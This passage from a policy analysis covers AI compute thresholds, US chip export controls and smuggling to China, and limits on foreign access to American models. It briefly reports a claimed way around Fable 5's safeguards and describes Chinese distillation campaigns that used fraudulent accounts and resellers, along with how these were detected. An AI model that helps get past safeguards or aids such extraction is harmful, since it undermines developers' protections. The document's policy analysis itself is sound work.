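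A $2 million compliance bill is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took perhaps 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That suggests a run at the 10^25 line costs roughly $10 million, so $2 million of compliance would add about a fifth to the cost. Sacks's argument gets stronger in one respect as chips get cheaper, because the cost of training at a fixed line falls while lawyers and evaluators cost as much as before.

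Europe is the obvious place to get the data, because its duties have applied to models at 10^25 since August 2025, whatever the developer's revenue. Researchers could ask the smaller developers there what they spent on testing, security, legal advice and paperwork, how much of that they would have spent anyway, and how long the work delayed their releases. They could also check whether an unusual number of models are trained with just under 10^25. Kumar and Manning thought regulation might make developers less willing to release models above the line, and a cluster at 9 × 10^24 would be good evidence that developers find the duties burdensome enough to avoid.

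Spending would also have to be broken down by duty, because writing a framework costs far less than running a security programme that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. If security accounted for most of the cost, lawmakers could keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for testing and reporting and require the expensive security measures only for larger models.

### Adding a test of company size

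In an earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Its 2026 framework raised the revenue figure fivefold. Anthropic has an interest in where these numbers are set, as do investors in start-ups.

A revenue test makes sure that a company can afford its duties, but it doesn't make the company's models any safer. A small laboratory that publishes its weights may earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people download, and a start-up can get a very capable model cheaply by distilling a larger one. The test is a good idea if nearly all dangerous models come from rich companies, but a bad one if a cheap open model is the first to do serious harm.

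Lawmakers can also lighten the burden on small developers without exempting them entirely. California does this by requiring a safety framework only from large companies. A government could go further and pay for independent tests of small developers' models. Oversight would cost society as much as before, but it would no longer put start-ups at a disadvantage. Anthropic's framework suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, though mainly to keep them independent.

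### How a fixed line ages

If the compute behind the largest models grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes the frontier to move ten times further above a fixed line is:

**Years = ln 10 / ln g**

If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, close to the long-run trend, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the Act's threshold of 10^25. Three more years on trend would have brought the frontier to about 4.6 × 10^27. Sacks's figure of 10^27 implies slower growth of about 2.7 times a year, or 2.3 years for a tenfold increase. Either Sacks has understated the gap or the growth of training runs has slowed, which would fit with OpenAI using less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

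Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants to examine the newest abilities should keep its threshold at a fixed fraction of the compute used at the frontier, so that the two rise together. One-fifth of 10^27, for example, would now put the threshold at 2 × 10^26. A government worried about one particular ability, such as help with making a virus, should lower its threshold as training gets more efficient. If efficiency nearly doubles each year, as Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggested, a threshold set at 10^25 in December 2023 should by now have fallen to about 1.5 × 10^24. The right thresholds for these two purposes could already differ by a factor of more than 100.

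### Lines that move

A frontier-relative threshold covers every model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A fixed threshold catches more new models every year, so a regulator with a small, steady staff would find the frontier-relative threshold much easier to work with.

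Developers would find it harder, since whether the law applied to them would depend on what their rivals had trained, sometimes in secret. One very large training run could also suddenly release every other developer from its duties. An agency could avoid sudden changes by announcing a number once a year, and could keep models known to be dangerous on its list whatever their size. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least annually and says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. California's technology department has to recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only legislators can make them.

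The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold itself, but it doesn't appear to have done so. One likely reason is that the threshold only creates a presumption, so officials can correct individual mistakes without changing it for everyone. They have also had little experience with enforcement, since the Commission's power to fine these developers only began in August 2026. Raising the threshold now would end oversight of many models before anyone had measured what that oversight costs or finds.

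### A much lower line for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a cap on training compute of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much. The main drawback of such a cap is that it would prevent people from building many useful models, and whether that is justified depends on how likely larger models are to cause a catastrophe. The choice of number also depends on whether inspectors could detect a violation.

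Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size holds about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of their top speed. A thousand chips could perform 10^24 operations in the same time, in a building that uses about one megawatt and looks much like any other. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips from the factory works at any threshold, but chips already in circulation get harder to find as the threshold falls. They estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of advanced AI chips have no known owner.

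## Chip export controls and the speed of China's catch-up

Some of the AI chips with no known owner are almost certainly in China. The United States has banned sales of its most capable AI chips there since October 2022, to limit Chinese companies' ability to build and run AI models on a large scale. It has changed the rules several times since, and as of December 2026 Congress is close to tightening them again.

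### The choice in December 2026

A year earlier, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to China. Officials still decide on licences case by case. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

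| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips on a par with Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
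| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron |

The H200 is still the best chip that Washington lets China buy, so the ban on Blackwell sales would mainly stop officials from allowing them later. The other provisions could make a difference sooner. The Commerce Department has already acted on remote use, with a rule that took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule addresses a gap that let Chinese companies rent time abroad on chips they couldn't legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

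Whether the controls work depends on four questions: how far they cut China's computing power, how many chips reach China anyway, how much a shortage of chips holds back China's best models, and how far the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Someone could believe that the controls sharply cut China's computing power and still oppose them, because they think the shortage barely slows China's models or is creating a strong rival to Nvidia.

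### How much computing power the controls remove

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they come to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

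China also has chips from earlier years and from abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips.

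*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected a much smaller gap, with 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China by the end of 2025. That ratio of about three to one counts weak and strong chips equally. About 1.9 million of the Chinese total were chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. An H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20.

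The controls probably account for much of the gap. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. A fifth of Nvidia's output this year would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what Huawei will make. But Chinese companies might not have bought that many. By Epoch AI's count, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

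In December 2025, just after the administration approved H200 exports to China, McGuire warned that exporting three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

Actual sales were tiny by comparison. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. Beijing seems to be a large part of the reason. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 shipments while the Chinese government promoted domestic chips. Beijing had also restricted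 H20 imports in 2025, after Washington allowed sales to resume.

McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and China took very few. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but it may also have decided that depending on an American supplier was too risky. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

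Washington's choice about licences matters much less while Beijing discourages purchases. If the two governments let through 40,000 chips a year, a complete ban would cut China's supply of computing power by the equivalent of a few per cent of Huawei's output. If Beijing stopped discouraging purchases and Washington allowed three million, China would get several times as much new computing power as Huawei can provide.

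### Chips that get through anyway

Smuggling has supplied China with far more chips than the H200 licences have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power there. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. Epoch AI added up the chips allegedly smuggled according to indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips each one handles. These approaches gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, but both depend on investigative reporting and some of the same cases. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected,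 for which Epoch AI considered values from 10% to 80%.

Customs records are a separate source of evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

The case that has drawn the most attention is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

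The Justice Department is leading a criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed. American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after that.

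The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he had never given her confidential information. But after years of saying there was no evidence of smuggling, he conceded at the hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

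Whether or not Megaspeed's 50,000 chips reached China makes little difference to the country's total computing power. They are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate. The case is stronger evidence about enforcement. If a supplier with every reason to check can lose track of 50,000 chips at one customer, American officials are unlikely to keep track of exported chips by reading paperwork.

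Renting is even harder to measure. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would be renting several times as much compute as they have at home, and the controls would hardly limit them. Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute fits the bottom of the range much better than the top.

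The controls still have some effect despite leaks on this scale. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and all the smuggling through 2025 brought in less than a quarter of what three million H200s would have provided in one year. But smugglers respond to new restrictions. After the United States halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, dealers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in China over the next three months.

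Better tracking might reduce the leaks. Nvidia now says that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to install software that can track the chips for government audits. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. The Chip Security Act would make such tracking a legal requirement for Nvidia and its competitors.

### How far behind a shortage of chips should leave China

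The formula for how fast the frontier moves away from a fixed threshold can also show how long a lag a given shortage should cause. Suppose American developers have *R* times as much training compute as Chinese ones, and both sides' compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The lag is the time since American developers had the amount that Chinese developers have today:

**Lag in years = ln R / ln g**

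If controls hold China to a fifth of America's compute and *g* is 4.5, the lag is about 1.1 years. It is also about 1.1 years if *g* is 4.1, the figure *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives for annual growth since 2010, or 4.2, McGuire's figure for annual growth since 2018.

Measured lags are much shorter. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag of three to seven months behind the best closed models is also a rough estimate of China's lag behind the United States. *US vs China*, an unsigned dashboard, cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023.

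One reason for the difference is that the formula counts only compute. Better training methods let a Chinese developer match last year's American model with less compute. If efficiency doubles each year, roughly the rate Patel and Han found, and Chinese companies adopt better methods as soon as American companies do, *g* should be 4.5 × 2, or 9, and the lag falls to nine months.

Slower growth at the frontier has the opposite effect. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips forever. The table shows the lag for gaps of several sizes.

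| China's compute relative to America's | Compute grows 4.5× a year | Compute grows 4.5×, efficiency doubles | Compute grows 2.5×, efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth (the example above) | 13 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| A seventh (roughly the shares since 2022) | 16 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| A twenty-fifth (Huawei's 2026 output against Nvidia's) | 26 months | 18 months | 24 months |

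Even the shortest of these is longer than the measured lags. With growth of nine times a year, a seven-month lag would imply that American developers have an effective advantage of about 3.6 times, and a three-month lag would imply only 1.7 times.

The tests may make Chinese models look better than they are. If public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, as one analysis of open models concluded, the true lag is more like six to fourteen months, and there is no surprisingly short lag to explain. American companies may also keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do. If so, comparing release dates understates the lag.

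Alternatively, the Chinese companies that build the best models may have more compute than China's share suggests. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, Kimi's short lag is partly a result of smuggling and poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips.

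CSIS argues that China needs only one laboratory to keep up, so comparisons should focus on whether it can gather enough chips in one place rather than on national totals. American chips are spread across several competing companies, most of which also use them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had about as much computing power as all the chips used by xAI, a leading American developer. If Beijing had given them all to one company, that company could have trained on xAI's scale while China as a whole remained far behind.

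The argument is sound, but there is little sign that China has done this with its own chips. CSIS thought China could probably match clusters of 100,000 chips and later build ones of 300,000 to a million. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. CSIS also warns that China might hide large clusters inside existing industrial sites, and companies can train a model across several data centres. American chip exports would make large clusters easier to build. McGuire calculates that if four Chinese companies shared three million H200s equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as large as the biggest one operating in late 2025.

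Chinese developers can also save compute by copying published methods or training on American models' answers, and chip controls can't prevent either. If copying explains most of the short lag, China will stay a few months behind however few chips it has, until it needs to do something American companies haven't already done.

Finally, the controls may not have had their full effect yet. Chinese companies trained many of their models on chips they bought before the rules tightened, and Huawei relied on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that a stockpile of chips made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. CSIS expected China to keep up in the short run by combining smuggled, weakened and domestic chips, but thought this would fail once training a single model took millions of chips.

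Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes. If smuggling has shortened the lag, that is a reason to enforce the controls better, whereas copying would be a reason to expect less of them. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint, which suggests that the shortage holds it back somewhat.

China probably had about two million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output would bring that to nearly three million, and adding three million H200s would about double the total. By the formula's rough estimate, doubling China's compute should shorten its lag by four to six months, depending on whether efficiency gains are included. Without any chip smuggling, China would have had a third less compute, and its lag should be two or three months longer. These effects are large if the true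 lag is seven months.

A shortage of chips also limits how much China can use its models once it has trained them. With a seventh of the compute, it can run about a seventh as many copies of an equally demanding model, even if the model is only three months behind. That matters to anyone worried about large-scale hacking or economic competition. McGuire adds that Chinese companies had no large AI data centres abroad in 2025, and that American exports could let them start competing for customers in other countries.

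### What the controls do for Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's case for selling to China is mainly about who will supply the world's AI chips. Huang told the Senate that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei. Huawei then has more money for research, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. On this view, the controls give America a few years of advantage but leave it with a permanent competitor, which could eventually sell to the rest of the world too.

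Huawei has grown, and Tom's Hardware reports that it expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Its chips are better value than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data in and out of memory per dollar, which often matters more for running a model than for training one.

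Software support for Chinese chips is also improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to power training. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips in April 2026, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used those chips for some of the training. But Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei did not say which ones used its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

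Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei has enough customers but too few chips to sell. IFP, an American think tank, argues that letting Nvidia back into China would barely slow Huawei, because export controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips China can make and Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips by restricting American ones.

The production figures support this for the next few years. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly, and China can't make much of it yet. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes that year, it would reach only 11%. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors on a given area of silicon as TSMC, because the controls keep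 it from buying the best machines. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to do so is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

The supporters' reply is weaker over a longer period. When a company can already sell everything it makes, new customers don't increase its output this year, but they let it charge more and borrow more to build factories. The limit on machines could also ease. CSIS notes that in 2022 SMIC made chips more advanced than experts had thought possible with its older machines, and that Huawei built a successful operating system after the United States restricted its use of Android in 2019. In both cases, restrictions gave a Chinese company a reason to make something it might otherwise have bought.

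Forecasts differ by several years. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an industry analysis, predicts that foreign constraints will stop holding back China's AI chips in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 and doubts that China will produce its own versions of the most advanced machines before then. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* says China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States on compute after 2030, partly because American companies will run short of electricity. Epoch AI's forecast deserves the most weight up to 2028 because it analyzes memory, manufacturing and chip design separately. Futurum relies more on Huawei's revenue, which can rise quickly from a low base even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia.

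The year since the H200 approval is a partial test of Nvidia's argument. Washington offered China better chips, but Chinese companies bought few of them, and Huawei's production was still on course to nearly double. This suggests that relaxing the controls won't slow Huawei as long as Beijing wants it to grow. The controls may still have helped Huawei by persuading Beijing to give up on American suppliers, but if so, lifting them now wouldn't reverse the effect.

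### When the advantage is needed

Export controls reduce China's supply of chips almost at once, but any boost they give to Chinese chipmaking takes years, because companies have to build factories and learn to run them. A policy that keeps China behind in 2028 could therefore leave it further along in 2036 than if it had kept buying from Nvidia.

Suppose controls immediately divide China's compute by *m*. After *d* years, the investment they provoked starts to multiply China's compute by an extra factor *h* each year, compared with what would have happened without controls. China is back where it would have been after:

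**Crossover time = d + ln m / ln h**

If controls halve China's compute, as refusing three million H200s might have done, *m* is 2. With invented values of three years for *d* and 1.2 for *h*, the crossover comes after 6.8 years, in late 2033, or in 2031 if *h* is 1.5. Controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have had until the crossover, and more after it.

Two officials can accept all of these numbers and still disagree about the controls. One who thinks the United States most needs its advantage before 2030, perhaps because they expect AI to transform military power by then, should favour the controls in either case. Another who expects the decisive period to be the late 2030s should be much more worried about what Huawei will be making by then. But an early lead might last if the leader can use its better models to improve the next ones, which would give the second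 official a reason to favour the controls too.

If controls on chipmaking machines hold *h* down to 1.05, they delay the crossover to about 17 years out, beyond most people's planning horizon. Somebody worried about the 2030s could therefore support the MATCH Act while letting Nvidia sell chips to China, rather than choosing between Nvidia's position and the senators'. China would get more computing power now but find it harder to make its own chips.

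But the same objection applies to restricting machines, which gives Chinese toolmakers an opportunity just as restricting chips gave Huawei one. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and Chinese toolmakers would like those customers. Machines are harder to copy than chips, so the toolmakers should take longer to catch up, but when they did, they would remove the main constraint on Huawei.

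The crossover also depends on whether Beijing accepts American chips. If it refuses them whatever Washington decides, *m* is close to 1 and the controls achieve little in the short run. They also bring Huawei little extra business, because it gets those customers either way. The rules on smuggling, renting and machines then have much more effect than the rules on licences.

The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell sales could end in mid-2028. A ban that short would capture much of the early benefit and end before a new Chinese factory could produce many chips. However, companies look many years ahead when deciding whether to build factories, and few Chinese executives would count on Congress letting the ban expire.

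### Results that would change each side's mind

The case for the controls would weaken if Huawei escaped the limit on its supply. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output using Chinese memory will be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. If the true figure were 10%, the controls on chipmaking machines would have failed to hold Huawei back, and refusing to sell American chips would deprive China of much less. The case would also weaken if a Chinese company trained a model entirely on Huawei chips, without relying on an American model's answers, and the model came within three months of the American frontier on unpublished tests. That would be strong evidence that a shortage of chips doesn't hold Chinese developers back much.

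Nvidia and other critics should reconsider if Huawei's output stays near 1% while China's lag grows to more than a year. The controls would be slowing Chinese AI without creating much of a rival, at least for this decade. Critics could still make an argument about the 2030s, but it would depend on a chip industry that had shown little sign of catching up. Their case would be stronger if Huawei's customers cancelled orders or SMIC delayed new factories after Beijing started allowing large purchases from Nvidia, because this would show that American sales can slow Chinese chipmaking.

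The new restrictions on renting chips could provide evidence sooner. If Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute, losing all of them would lengthen its lag by roughly four to six months. The effect would be smaller at first, because chips already in China will stay there. Researchers could test the best Chinese models every few months on problems their developers have never seen, and check trade records and grey-market prices to see whether chip smuggling has fallen. If smuggling and renting fell sharply but the lag had not grown two years later, the case for strict chip controls would be much weaker.

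## Restricting foreign access to American models

Chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from using an American model over the internet and training its own model on the answers. The United States could try to prevent this by limiting who abroad may use American models. In June 2026 it briefly imposed such a limit, though for a different reason.

### The June shutdown

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

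The department seems to have been worried about hacking rather than copying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It says the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the marginal uplift was close to zero, and the order would have protected very little even if Anthropic could have applied it to foreigners alone. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the department's letter gave no details of its concern.

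The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the government let some American companies use Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. According to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on June 30 after a review, and access began to return the next day.

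Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It had no system for telling foreign users from American ones, so a rule restricting foreign access also cut off many Americans. A government that wants to restrict only foreign access needs such a system to be in place first.

### The September accusations

In a joint advisory on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names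 six Chinese AI firms*.

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns in which three of the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts in six weeks, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

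| Company | When Anthropic's accusation became public | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |

The scale of the campaigns is a poor measure of how much the companies depend on them, although the advisory argues that it shows this. MiniMax sent Claude nearly four times as many requests as Moonshot did, yet Moonshot went on to build the best open model. Anthropic can count only the requests it caught, and a company might learn more from 100,000 well-chosen answers than from ten million carelessly chosen ones.

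Some of the advisory's details also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after both DeepSeek models first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions. The mistake doesn't cast much doubt on whether the copying happened, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details of what the copying contributed.

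### How much copying helps

The case for restricting access depends first on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from training on American models' answers, and how much from their own research, data and chips. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, an American official said Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

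These statements could both be true. Suppose China would be twelve months behind without any of these factors and is actually five months behind. If copying accounts for four of the seven months gained, it is the main reason for the gain but still only one factor. Neither side gave Reuters an estimate of how much copying contributes, and the choice of whether to restrict access depends on that amount.

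Several independent writers think that losing access to American models' answers would have only a small effect on Chinese AI companies. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese companies would not be massively hampered without them. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Moonshot is one of those independent laboratories, so even a temporary setback might make the best Chinese model lag noticeably further behind.

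ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the nearest thing to a comparison group because it banned its staff from distilling rivals' models in 2023, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. The article describes ByteDance's benchmark results as less impressive than its commercial success. Moonshot is a fraction of ByteDance's size and has done better on benchmarks. That fits the view that distilling rivals' models helps a lot, but the two companies differ in many other ways, and one comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from distillation.

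Experiments can isolate the teacher model's contribution, at least for small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. It trained another copy only on questions and final answers.

| What the student learned from | School-level word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|
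| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from American models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The worked solutions added about 50 points on the easier test and only one to five on the harder one. Even the 50 points may overstate how much the teachers contributed. A model that scores below 1% on school problems probably isn't setting out its answers in the expected form, and it could learn that form from almost any worked solutions.

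*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested student models on longer tasks. The students could consult a stronger model during training but worked alone in the final test. They succeeded on 59.8% of tasks on average, compared with 52.1% for students that learned only from their own successful attempts. On two outside tests of programming and computer use, the students trained with the stronger model gained 4 to 10 points.

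That second comparison is more useful for policy, because a Chinese company that lost access to American models would keep training with the next best source it could find. But both experiments used student models with under 10 billion parameters, and a student that is already nearly as good as its teacher probably has less to learn from it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that copying a model doesn't transfer all of its abilities. The advisory says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, which was released on July 16. A week later, British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards may be part of the reason, since a model that refuses most hacking requests produces few hacking answers to train on. But by November, Moonshot's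 next model, K3.1 Pro, was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and it is unclear how much of that improvement came from copying.

Similarly, Z.ai presumably had little chance to copy the restricted Mythos Preview, yet its GLM-5.3 later matched that model's ability to build exploits. By then, according to the advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus models. Restricting one model evidently wasn't enough to stop Z.ai from matching this ability, but nobody knows how well Z.ai would have done with no American models to learn from.

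Copying probably shortens China's lag by a few weeks to several months. Several months would be a large effect, since the whole measured lag is three to seven months.

### Whether checks can stop it

Even if copying saves developers several months, a restriction is useful only if it prevents much of the copying without burdening everybody else too much. The record so far is discouraging. Anthropic was already refusing to sell access to Claude in China when it detected the copying campaigns it described in February. The companies got access through resellers, which run networks of accounts and mix copying requests with those of ordinary customers. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

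Limits on each customer's usage would not have caught Alibaba, because its 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy office worker might send. Anthropic finds such campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data. But MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, so detection has to be very fast to keep a copier away from the newest abilities.

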